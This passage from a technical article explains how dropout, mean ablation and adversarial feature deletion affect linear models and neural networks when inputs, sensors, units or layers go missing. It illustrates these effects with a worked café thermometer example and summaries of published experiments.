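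They also constructed a case with the opposite result, in which one feature is nearly perfect but needs a large weight. Dropout with any rate up to one half classifies every example correctly, while an L2 penalty in the range they studied keeps the weight too small and misclassifies at least one example in seven. Dropout suits problems where each feature is informative by itself, while an L2 penalty works better when the answer depends on features that often contradict one another.

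### Tests on neural networks

No comparable formula gives the weights of a deep network, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the same penalties fall when networks train on ablated data. They used three tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 9,861 | 24 | A credit applicant's risk estimate |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 |
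| Telco | 7,043 | 21 | Whether a customer leaves a telephone company |

The models ranged from linear ones with no hidden layers to networks with 10 hidden layers of 100 units each. Liu and colleagues standardised all features and ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

A feature in a deep network has no single weight, so Liu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to calculate its contribution. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value, averages the slope of the output over those steps, and multiplies the average by the distance moved. In the earlier network that predicted (a − 4)² extra drinks, moving the temperature from its average of 4 to 7 gives an average slope of 3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives a contribution of 9, which is the full rise in the prediction. For a linear model with centred features, the method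 returns the ordinary contributions. Liu and colleagues used the average slope in place of the weight when calculating the penalty for inverted dropout.

Raising the ablation rate lowered each method's associated penalty on all three datasets and at all the depths tested. This is the contribution penalty for mean ablation and the penalty on squared slopes for inverted dropout. Mean ablation also increased the squared slopes, which is consistent with the large single-variable weights it approaches in a linear model. Inverted dropout also moved the contribution penalty towards zero, because smaller slopes make all contributions smaller.

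The result for mean ablation is the more informative of the two. Inverted dropout could lower the penalty on squared slopes just by making the predictions flatter, because a network whose output hardly varies has small slopes. Flatter predictions would not make the contributions reinforce one another more strongly. The experiments show only that the penalties move in the predicted direction, not that training a deep network minimises the loss plus this penalty, as it does in the linear case.

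Predictive performance mostly declined as the ablation rate rose, apart from some insignificant improvements at low rates on the census data. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the rate by checking performance on held-out data. If that data contains only complete inputs, the check will tend to favour little or no ablation, because the linear theory predicts that training with ablation worsens performance on complete inputs. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the networks performed with features removed.

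## Testing a model with features missing

Lower penalties don't necessarily mean better predictions when a feature is missing. We can calculate the errors for the two thermometers with simple arithmetic. Their readings have a correlation of 0.9 and sales follow thermometer A exactly, so every error comes from the choice of weights or from a missing reading.

### The cost and the gain

The table gives average squared errors when the café replaces a failed thermometer's reading with that thermometer's average reading. Always predicting average sales gives an error of 1.

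| Rule | Weights on A and B | Both working | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, λ = 0.1 | 0.788 and 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.597 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, λ = 0.5 | 0.746 and 0.564 | 0.125 | 0.303 | 0.064 | 1 |
| Inverted dropout, λ = 0.5 | 0.373 and 0.282 | 0.154 | 0.572 | 0.393 | 1 |
| Refitted on B alone | 0 and 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |

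Least squares relies entirely on A, so it is perfect when A works and useless when A fails. Mean ablation at λ = 0.5 loses some accuracy when both thermometers work but cuts the error without A from 1 to 0.303. It is more accurate without B than with it, because its weights count the same heat twice when both readings are present.

Inverted dropout does worse in the first three columns because training fitted its weights to doubled readings. If the café also doubles the surviving reading when it uses the model, the errors fall to 0.303 and 0.064, the same as for mean ablation. An engineer would have to add this step, and the system would have to identify which thermometer had failed.

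If only A ever fails, mean ablation at λ = 0.5 raises the error by 0.125 in every hour that A works and lowers it by 0.697 in every hour that A fails. It therefore reduces the average error only if A is missing more than about 15% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is about 3%, because the error rises much less when A works.

The refitted rule has the lowest error possible without A. With a weight of w on B, the error is 1 + w² − 1.8w, which reaches its minimum of 0.19 at w = 0.9. The rest of the 0.303 comes from using one set of weights for every situation. A café that could detect the failure would do better to use least squares while A works and the refitted rule when it doesn't, with errors of 0 and 0.19. Estimating A's reading as 0.9 times B's and putting the estimate into the least-squares rule gives the same result as the refitted rule. But separate rules soon become impractical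 as inputs are added, since 20 inputs can be present or missing in more than a million combinations.

None of this helps when no other feature carries the lost information. Every rule has an error of 1 when both thermometers fail. Suppose sales also depend on table bookings, which are standardised and unrelated to temperature, with a weight of 2. Losing the bookings adds 4 to the error of the least-squares rule, the mean ablation rule and a rule refitted without bookings. Inverted dropout at λ = 0.5 halves the weight, which adds 1 to the error when the bookings are present, and the added error is still 4 when they are missing.

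### Random and worst-case removal

If one thermometer fails, and each is equally likely to fail, the average error is 0.5 for least squares and 0.184 for mean ablation at λ = 0.5. In the worst case, the loss of A, the errors are 1 and 0.303. The average is the right figure when engineers know how often each input fails, while the worst case matters when they don't, or when somebody removes features on purpose, as spammers do when they stop using words that identify their messages as spam.

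Preparing only for the worst case can increase the error when both thermometers work. Weights of 0.564 on A and 0.9 on B keep the error at 0.19 whichever thermometer fails, and no linear rule has a lower worst-case error for a single failure. With both working, though, the error rises to 0.294, more than twice that of mean ablation.

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers against an adversary that removes features. They argued that nobody can predict which features will disappear, and that random deletion may be a poor model of how features disappear. Their classifier sums weighted features and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. The margin is the total multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the answer is right. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is 0 if the margin is at least 1, and otherwise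 1 minus the margin.

In each training example, the adversary sets to zero the K features that contribute most to the margin. The loss becomes

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − margin + sum of the K largest contributions to the margin)

Training then chooses the weights that minimise the total of these worst-case losses plus an L2 penalty, which makes it a minimax problem.

In the earlier ice example, four rules had weights of 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 2 and 2, and 8 and −4, and all had a margin of 4 on an afternoon when the café did run out of ice. If K = 1, the adversary deletes the more helpful thermometer and leaves margins of 0, 1, 2 and −4, so the worst-case losses are 1, 0, 0 and 5. The method therefore rejects both the rule that depends on one thermometer and the rule whose contributions cancel, and the L2 penalty favours 2 and 2 over 3 and 1.

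Finding the worst deletion for one example only requires sorting the contributions. Globerson and Roweis turned the whole training problem into a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. Its size grows with the number of examples times the number of features, and they considered it feasible for about a thousand of each.

They also described a version in which the adversary must delete the same K features from every example. This is less pessimistic and closer to what happens when a sensor fails, since the same feature then stays missing from one example to the next. But their only practical method was to try every set of K features, and their experiments often needed K to be around ten, which gave far too many sets to try.

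### Three tests of the minimax classifier

Globerson and Roweis compared their minimax classifier with an ordinary linear support vector machine. In the synthetic test, one of 20 features had a weight of 5 in the rule that generated the answers, and the others each had a weight of −2. The researchers deleted the strong feature from the test examples with increasing probability. The support vector machine's error rose, while the error of the minimax classifier with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. All the error rates, read from graphs, were between about 20% and 30%.

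The second test used handwritten digits in pairs that are easy to confuse, such as 4 and 9. The classifiers trained on only 50 images of each digit, then classified images with up to 150 of their 784 pixels deleted at random. Error rates ranged from about 10% to 40% overall, and the minimax classifier's rose more slowly as more pixels were deleted. The best K was typically about 10 to 20, far below the number of pixels deleted. That makes sense because random deletion mostly removes pixels that matter less than the ones an adversary would choose.

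For spam, they trained on 50 emails at a time from two collections, one public and one from an author's own mailbox. On the public collection, the minimax classifier did better than the ordinary one even with no words deleted. They suggest that the ordinary classifier overfitted the small sample or that the spam changed over time. On the private collection, the minimax classifier did better with up to 20 of the 185 terms deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common class, an error of about 40%.

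These results support the method for small training sets, where relying on a few features is especially risky. But the ordinary classifier never trained on examples with features missing, so the tests can't separate the benefit of worst-case deletion from the benefit of any deletion. The researchers also chose K separately for each level of damage, using held-out examples with the same number of deletions. A café that doesn't know how many inputs will fail couldn't tune its model that way.

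### Dropout as a defence against a different adversary

In *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2023) prove that dropout, which deletes features at random, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. This means that dropout chooses the weights that minimise the expected loss under the worst probability distribution an adversary could pick from a specified set.

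Here the adversary multiplies each feature by a random number. The multipliers must be independent of one another and of the data. Each must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − λ) and have a mean of 1. The adversary chooses their distributions to maximize the expected loss.

For a linear model with squared error and the same distribution for every multiplier, the damage to one example is

added error = variance of the multipliers × Σ w²x²

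where the sum runs over the features' weights w and values x. At λ = 0.5, the multipliers can range from 0 to 2. If each is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, their variance is 0.25. If each is 0 or 2, the variance is 1, the largest possible under the constraints. The adversary therefore deletes each feature half the time and doubles it the other half, which is exactly inverted dropout.

The general proof relies on the loss being convex in the weighted sum, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. Spreading a multiplier towards the ends of its range while keeping its average at 1 therefore never lowers the expected loss. So the average loss in dropout training is an upper limit on the expected loss when any allowed multipliers corrupt the training data. Blanchet and colleagues also show that the theorem holds with a different ablation rate for each feature.

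| | Adversary in Globerson and Roweis | Adversary in Blanchet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which K features to delete from each example | The distribution of each feature's random multiplier |
| Can the damage depend on the example and its correct answer? | Yes | No |
| Surviving features under the worst choice | Unchanged | Divided by 1 − λ |
| Limit on the damage | K deletions per example | Multipliers that average 1 and stay within a fixed range |

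The multipliers must average 1, which excludes an ordinary broken sensor. A thermometer that is dead 10% of the time and accurate otherwise has an average multiplier of 0.9. Inverted dropout has an average training loss of 0.373 at λ = 0.5, which would be the limit on its average error if the multipliers averaged 1. But if each thermometer fails independently half the time and nobody doubles the surviving readings, the four errors in its row of the two-thermometer table average 0.530. Doubling the surviving readings brings that average back to 0.373.

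Another restriction is the assumption that features fail independently, since two thermometers on one power supply fail together. For correlated noise, Blanchet and colleagues describe "block dropout", which removes groups of features together. They also show that the result depends on convexity, so it doesn't carry over to deep networks in general.

They recommend an ablation rate of c/√n, where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant estimated from the data. When n is large, a suitable c makes the training loss exceed the expected loss on new, complete data with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Four times as much data halves the recommended rate, which suits a model that might overfit. But collecting more sales records doesn't make the café's thermometer fail less often, so an engineer preparing for missing inputs also needs to take the failure rate into account.

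### Sensor loss and noise in event detection

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, trained deep networks to detect events such as small earthquakes and machine faults. The data came from seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and industrial vibration sensors, all converted to a common eight-channel format. During training, sensor dropout set each channel to zero with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one.

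The main detector, CEPHALON, contains several parallel pathways. Kurosawa trained it both with and without sensor dropout, and trained three simpler networks with sensor dropout. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen event a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5. Every detector scored at least 0.99 on intact data.

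| Detector | Sensor dropout in training | 4 of 8 channels lost | 7 of 8 channels lost | Noise at −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | No | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.603 |
| CEPHALON | Yes | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Yes | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | Yes | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.698 |

The last column gives results with noise added and all eight channels present. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the signal. Sensor dropout in training raised CEPHALON's AUC in this test from 0.603 to 0.899, even though training never included added noise. Kurosawa suggests that a network which cannot rely on any one channel is harder to mislead with noise in some of them. But the two convolutional networks had the same training and scored close to chance, so sensor dropout alone doesn't protect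 against noise.

The sensor-loss columns give the direct evidence about missing features. Sensor dropout raised CEPHALON's AUC by 0.241 when four channels were missing, but by only 0.043 when seven were missing. It did not measurably reduce performance on intact data. At a dropout rate of 0.2, about 6% of training windows lose four or more channels, but fewer than one in 10,000 loses seven. The rarity of seven-channel loss in training doesn't fully explain the small gain, since the convolutional networks did much better with the same training. Kurosawa also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a test with only one working channel.

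Kurosawa attributes the simpler networks' tolerance of sensor loss to sensor dropout, but this is not established because those networks were not also trained without it. CEPHALON was trained both with and without sensor dropout, and the effect is large when four channels are lost.

### How much accuracy the protection costs

The linear theory predicts that training a model to cope with missing features will make it worse on complete inputs, and this happens in some networks. *AffectVerse* (2026) describes a model that recognises emotions from several modalities, or kinds of input. The paper reports results for three rates of modality dropout, which removes whole modalities at random during training. Without dropout, the model's score fell by 5.12 points when a modality was missing. A rate of 0.15 reduced this gap by 63%, to about 1.9 points, but lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57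 points. A rate of 0.30 reduced the gap to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95.

Adding each gap to the corresponding cost on complete inputs gives the total drop from the original model's score with complete inputs to the new model's score with a modality missing. This drop is about 2.5 points at a rate of 0.15 and 2.6 points at 0.30. If the gaps and costs refer to the same average scores, the gap is smaller at 0.30 because the model became worse on complete inputs, and the higher rate gave no benefit when a modality was missing.

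Training with missing features does not always reduce accuracy on complete data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, trained systems that recommend products from images and text. During training, they randomly erased all the images or all the text from a customer's history. They measured retention, the share of the original accuracy that remains when data is missing. When 95% of items lacked either images or text, retention was 61% with this training and 22% without it, and accuracy on complete data was essentially unchanged. Across four systems and four product categories, the training multiplied retention by between 1.0 (no improvement) and 3.2 when text was missing.

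*HeteroWear* (2026) recognises activities from wearable sensors, and removing sensors during training even improved its results on complete data. A baseline had a macro-F1 score, which gives each activity equal weight, of 0.741 and kept 76.0% of that under sensor loss. Training the network to reconstruct hidden parts of its input raised the score to 0.758 but lowered retention to 73.9%. A version that also trained with structured sensor dropout scored 0.801 and kept 81.1%. Hiding data during training helped most here when it imitated the failures in the test, so hiding data isn't enough by itself.

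These gains on complete data are consistent with the theory, which compares errors on the population that the training data came from. Real networks learn from limited samples and often face new conditions, so making them depend less on a few inputs can improve their predictions even when no features are missing.

### When the other inputs cannot replace what was lost

Some modalities have no adequate substitute. *ModalImmune* (2026) describes a method for training models to withstand the loss of a modality, and tests it on videos of people giving opinions. The model identified positive and negative opinions with 91.2% accuracy from the transcript alone, 70.2% from the sound alone and 69.7% from the picture alone. These results were better than those of rival methods, but accuracy was still about 21 points lower with only sound or pictures than with only words.

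*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reconstructing missing data before classification. It used heart recordings with 12 channels, called leads, and a generative model trained to fill gaps in a lead from the rest of the same lead. When parts of a lead were missing, filling them in raised the average AUC of all three classifiers, by up to 0.038. When whole leads were missing, filling them in lowered the AUC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with leaving them at zero. The generative model didn't use the other leads, so it had no data for reconstructing an absent one, and its invented signal could mislead the classifier. An imputer that used the other leads might do better, as the estimate of A from B did in the café example.

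The wider benchmark covered nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets and six models. On seven of the nine datasets, losing whole channels did more harm than losing stretches of time. Zheng and colleagues applied the same kind of damage in training and testing, so these figures measure how well models cope with the kinds of failure they were trained on. ShaSpec had the smallest average drop, from an AUC of 0.799 to 0.787. Maestro, which was trained with gradually increasing dropout, fell further, from 0.856 to 0.825, but still had the higher AUC with data missing.

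A different design avoids much of the problem by giving each sensor its own network and averaging the networks' predictions. A missing sensor then leaves the other networks' inputs unchanged. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) reports that losing any one wearable device lowered such a system's macro-F1 by less than 0.9 points. However, separate networks cannot learn patterns that depend on two sensors together.

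### A test protocol

The test should begin with the value that the model will receive when an input fails. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists three common placeholders for a missing modality: zeros, a special token that marks the gap, and a learned vector. Real faults add others. Suppose thermometer A averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2. It might fail by repeating an old reading unrelated to today's temperature, or by reporting 0 °C. The errors with B still working are:

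| Value received from A | Least squares | Mean ablation, λ = 0.5 | Inverted dropout, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its average | 1 | 0.303 | 0.572 |
| An old reading | 2 | 0.859 | 0.711 |
| 0 °C | 101 | 56.0 | 14.5 |

Mean ablation is the better training method if the café can detect the fault and insert the average. If it can't, inverted dropout is better, because its smaller weight on A limits the error caused by a false reading. A test with only one replacement value would not show that the better method depends on which value is used.

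Next, the engineer lists the inputs that fail together. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) groups channels by device and type of measurement. In one dataset, 113 channels on 19 devices form 39 groups. A flat battery removes every channel on a device, so removing channels one at a time would badly underestimate the damage.

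In *FeatureBoost*, O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues compared removing single features with removing groups of them. They encoded a number in several redundant ways and corrupted features by substituting values from other examples. Their method, FeatureBoost, trains a series of models to rely on different features, and it kept an advantage when they corrupted whole encodings together. Two other ways of combining models, AdaBoost and a simple mixture, did much worse under group corruption than under scattered corruption. AdaBoost did well when its training data was corrupted in the same way as the test data, but could do poorly when the corruption differed. Engineers should therefore test a model with at least one pattern of failure that was not used in training.

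The main result is a set of removal curves, which plot the loss against the number of inputs or groups removed. One curve should show the average and spread of the loss over random choices, and another should show the loss for the worst choice. With eight channels there are only 70 ways to lose four, so engineers can test them all. With more inputs they need a search. A search that removes the most damaging input, then the next, is quick but can miss redundant pairs, such as the thermometers in the ice machine. Including known groups as candidates for removal reduces this risk. Engineers should find the worst set on one sample of data and measure its effect on another, because some sets will look harmful by chance.

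A worst-case test for a dead sensor should remove the same set of features from every case, choosing the set whose loss does the most harm overall. In spam or a form with optional questions, the missing features can differ from case to case, so the adversary of Globerson and Roweis is the better model. Tests should also report results for complete and incomplete cases separately. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) reports that two models lost 4.7 and 2.9 points of AUC when one modality was missing with probability 0.5. About half the cases in that test were complete, so these figures probably understate the harm in cases where a modality is missing.

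For the most important failures, the engineer should also train a new model without the missing inputs, as ROAR does, and run it on the same cases. In the café example, the refitted rule has an error of 0.19, the lowest possible using B alone, so better training could still improve on 0.303. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a medical version of this comparison. Models that predict the risk from pneumonia using measurements taken before and after admission do poorly on patients who haven't been admitted yet, and models trained only on the earlier measurements are more accurate for them.

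With deep networks and limited data, the refitted model is a useful benchmark, but the original model can outperform it even with features missing. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) tested a system that describes a person's activities using a few body-worn sensors. Training on data from all 15 sensor positions gave substantially better results than training only on the positions available in use. If the original model beats the refitted one, it probably learned something from the extra inputs that remains useful without them.

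Finally, the engineer weights each loss by how often that failure occurs. Suppose both thermometers work 90% of the time, each fails alone 4% of the time, and both fail together 2% of the time. If missing readings are replaced with averages, the expected error is 0.060 for least squares, 0.058 for mean ablation at λ = 0.1 and 0.147 at λ = 0.5. Switching to a refitted rule whenever one thermometer fails lowers the expected error to 0.028. Of this, 0.020 comes from the hours when both thermometers are down, and the café could reduce that part by putting them on separate power supplies.

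## Training with hidden units or layers dropped

Training can change how much weight the café's rule gives each thermometer, but it can't make a thermometer measure something else. It can change what a hidden unit represents, because it also adjusts the earlier layers that compute the unit's value. If dropout removes a hidden unit on half the training examples, training can reduce the weight on that unit, as it would for an input. It can also copy the unit's signal into other units, move the calculation to a layer without dropout, or stop representing the feature.

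### What a copy costs

Suppose m units carry the same feature, and dropout removes each unit independently with probability λ. All m disappear together with probability λ^m, so

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − λ^m

The drawback is that one feature takes up m units. The table shows the trade-off in a layer of 64 units, each carrying only one feature.

| Units per feature | At least one survives, λ = 0.1 | At least one survives, λ = 0.5 | All survive, λ = 0.5 | Features that fit in 64 units |
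|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 64 |
| 2 | 99% | 75% | 25% | 32 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 93.75% | 6.25% | 16 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 8 |

One surviving copy is enough if a later unit switches on whenever any copy is active, like the ice machine with two thermometers. A plain weighted sum, however, depends on how many copies survive. With inverted dropout and equal weights on the m copies, the sum is right on average, but its mean squared error is λ/((1 − λ)m) times the squared signal. At λ = 0.5, the error equals the squared signal for one copy, half of it for two and a quarter for four.

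Whether copying a feature is worthwhile depends on what else the units could do. For example, a layer might have four units available for four features, which lower the loss by 6, 5, 1 and 1 whenever at least one copy is not dropped. The table gives the expected reduction in loss for three ways of assigning the units to features.

| Units assigned to the four features | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
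| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11.70 | 6.50 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 11.34 | 7.50 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 10.89 | 8.25 |

The layer should keep all four features at the low rate, but at the high rate it should discard the two minor ones and copy the others. If a feature is worth v and already has k copies, another copy adds vλ^k(1 − λ), which shrinks as k grows. Discarding features is therefore less useful in a wider layer. With eight units at λ = 0.5, the best assignment keeps all four features, with 3, 3, 1 and 1 copies. If the features were equally valuable, a first copy of a new feature would always be worth more than a second copy of an old one.

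### Calculations that need several units

When several units carry copies of a signal, the signal survives dropout as long as one of them is kept. A calculation that needs k different units at once is disrupted if any of them is dropped. If each unit is dropped independently with probability λ, all k are kept with probability (1 − λ)^k. At λ = 0.5, this is 25% for two units and about 6% for four. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) show in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that dropout weakens the training signal for interactions among k units by this factor, so a network learns them more slowly than effects that involve fewer units.

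This is useful when the interactions are spurious. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict pure noise from 25 inputs. Dropout reduced the false patterns the networks learned, especially those that combined several inputs.

Dropout's tendency to suppress interactions between features is a drawback when the interactions are real. Another test added a new category to a collection of newsgroup posts, and a post belonged to it if k extra random numbers all exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The best rate was zero for predicting the demand for shared bicycles in New York, which depends jointly on the hour and the day of the week.

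Copies can protect an interaction too, but the number of units needed grows quickly. If a calculation needs four features and each has four copies, the copies occupy 16 units, and all four features survive with probability 0.9375⁴, or 77%. Doing the calculation in a layer without dropout may take fewer units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, observed what looks like such a move. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, to recognise 365 kinds of place. In the original network, removing a fifth-layer unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. They therefore recorded, for each unit, the largest fall in accuracy for any one class.

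Zhou and colleagues then trained a version that also dropped half the units in the fifth layer. Its accuracy was 2% lower. The largest class-specific falls became much smaller in the fifth layer, where fewer units now matched a recognisable visual concept. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, the falls became larger, which they interpret as compensation. A researcher who examined only the fifth layer would conclude that the network depended less on single units, when some of that dependence had moved to the fourth layer.

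### Spreading as error correction

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise on a communication channel. Engineers protect messages from such noise by adding redundancy, so that the receiver can reconstruct the missing parts. Let C be the capacity of each layer, meaning the most information it can carry reliably without dropout. After L layers with dropout,

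capacity without redundancy ≈ C(1 − λ)^L

capacity with error correction ≈ C(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.2 and five layers, a code without redundancy retains about 33% of the original capacity, while a suitably redundant one retains 80%. The redundant code starts with less information in each layer but doesn't lose another fifth at every step. To test whether a network can learn such a code, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep one only to preserve its input while dropout removed units. After training, the information in its layers did not decay exponentially.

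They then looked for redundancy in a network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs. They measured the variance of a layer's activations along each of its main directions, from the largest to the smallest. If 64 units carry 16 signals in four copies each, all the variance lies along 16 of the 64 directions. In networks trained with more dropout, variance generally fell faster from one direction to the next, as expected from a more redundant code.

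But the measurement can't distinguish copying from discarding. A layer with 16 signals in 16 units and 48 inactive units would also have 16 directions. Marshall and Kirchner did not count how many neurons carried each feature, so their claim that dropout spreads features over neurons depends mainly on the capacity argument.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a way to count features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction stands for one feature. Over many inputs, they calculate each feature's share p of the total activity and then the number of effective features:

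F = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

H is the entropy of the shares. If four features each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the minor features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons, so some features must interfere with one another.

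They trained small networks on three sparse parity tasks of four bits each, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. The networks had 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. Wide networks were less sensitive to dropout than narrow ones, which lost features sharply.

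This result is compatible with the idea that dropout spreads features out, because a layer can have fewer features with each one spread over more neurons. Suppose a layer of 16 neurons starts with 16 equally active features, one per neuron, and dropout training leaves eight features, each spread over four neurons. That makes 32 links between features and neurons, so each neuron carries two features on average. The neurons are harder to interpret, even though the number of features has halved. The sparse autoencoder should find one direction for each feature however many neurons carry it, so spreading a feature over more neurons shouldn't raise the count.

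Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In this example, dropout makes the neurons polysemantic while superposition falls from 1 feature per neuron to 0.5. A researcher who looked only at single neurons could easily mistake the change for an increase in superposition.

Bereska and colleagues measured the fall in effective features, but their explanation for it is only a proposal. They suggest that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network discards its less essential features. The difference between narrow and wide networks fits this explanation, and the four-unit example shows the same pattern. The researchers describe the finding as preliminary.

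Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had not learned the task, rather than because training had made what they learned robust to dropout. Parity depends on all four bits together, and dropout slows the learning of such interactions. The feature count also depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so the relative fall is more informative than the absolute numbers.

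### Less superposition in toy models

An earlier blog post, *Superposition and Dropout*, includes a comparison that helps with the problem of accuracy. It describes tiny networks that compress a list of features into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct them. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most examples and dense if it is usually present. Sparse features can share neurons with little interference because they rarely occur together.

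With five very sparse features and two hidden neurons, the network without dropout represented all five features, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. With dropout on the hidden layer, it represented at most four, in pairs of opposite directions lined up with the neurons. Networks with 20 features and five hidden neurons also showed less superposition with dropout when the features were sparse. The dropout networks reconstructed their inputs less well, so the experimenter compared one with a network trained without dropout to the same performance. The latter still had much more superposition, so poorer performance alone doesn't explain the difference in these toy models.

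Dropout affects the pentagon and the copied features differently because the network reads them differently. A feature at a corner of the pentagon generally has part of its value on each of two neurons, and the network needs both parts to distinguish it from its neighbours. At λ = 0.5, both parts survive only 25% of the time. Aligning the feature with one neuron raises its chance of survival to 50%. When each neuron holds a full copy, the network needs only one of them, so spreading the feature across both neurons raises its chance of survival from 50% to 75%. Dropout therefore favours spreading a feature only if the surviving part is useful by itself.

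The post found one exception. When the features were dense and differed in importance, dropout led the network to weakly represent some minor features it would otherwise have ignored, and superposition rose slightly. This did not happen when all features were equally important. The post suggests that dropout makes interference less harmful, because two features interfere fully only when neither has lost a neuron, but it calls its explanations mostly speculative.

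Training on altered inputs is a partial parallel to dropout, and it can make a network discard fragile features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models, without dropout, on inputs with small changes chosen to cause the largest error. Of 100 features, 30 had large values and 70 had small ones that such changes could easily swamp. The models discarded exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity tested, including two levels at which ordinary training kept all 100. However, robustness does not always require fewer features. Bereska and colleagues found that the same kind of training increased the number of effective features in wide networks with easy tasks.

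### Removing units after training

If dropout leads a network to store copies of the same information in different units, the network should tolerate the loss of some units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that this protection would have a limit, because training encourages only as many copies as the network needs to withstand the dropout rate used. Training with 10% dropout would therefore do little to encourage the extra copies needed to withstand losing half the units.

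They tested this on networks with two hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks had the correct labels. Others had random labels and could only memorise the answer for each image. After training, the researchers set growing numbers of units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images. (Mean ablation was more damaging than zero ablation in their networks, so they used zero.)

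Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, accuracy soon began to fall in the networks that had memorised random labels. The networks trained on correct labels lost much less accuracy, and about the same amount at all three dropout rates. The dropout rate marked a clear limit only when the network had to store a separate answer for every image. A task with real regularities needs less capacity, which may leave room for more redundancy than the dropout rate requires.

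The fall can be abrupt because a correct answer may depend on many features at once, even though each feature becomes only gradually less likely to survive. Suppose an answer needs 20 features and each has two copies. If a share q of the units is missing, all 20 features survive with probability (1 − q²)^20. This is 82% with a tenth of the units removed, 15% with three tenths and 0.3% with half.

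Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over a batch of examples, also affects this tolerance. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without it, and the networks with it were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five most accurate on new images tolerated ablation better than the five least accurate. Robustness to ablation therefore doesn't reliably show that a network was trained with dropout.

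### Dropping whole layers

Skipping a transformer layer is equivalent to zero-ablating what it adds to the residual stream. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, a method of training transformers with randomly chosen layers missing. The goal was to train one large model from which an engineer could extract smaller ones without further training.

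The main test of LayerDrop used a 16-layer language model, with each layer dropped at a rate of 0.2 during training. The test measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With all layers in place, LayerDrop improved perplexity on the test text from 18.7 to 18.3. With every other layer removed, the model had a perplexity of 20.78 on a separate validation text. More training after the removal lowered this only to 20.56, so the eight remaining layers already worked well together.

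A transformer trained without LayerDrop did poorly when the researchers removed layers in the same way. Smaller models trained from scratch also did worse than the LayerDrop models with layers removed. At a drop rate of 0.2, fewer than one training pass in a hundred drops eight or more of 16 layers. The protection therefore extended to removing far more than was usually dropped in training, unlike in the networks that had memorised random labels.

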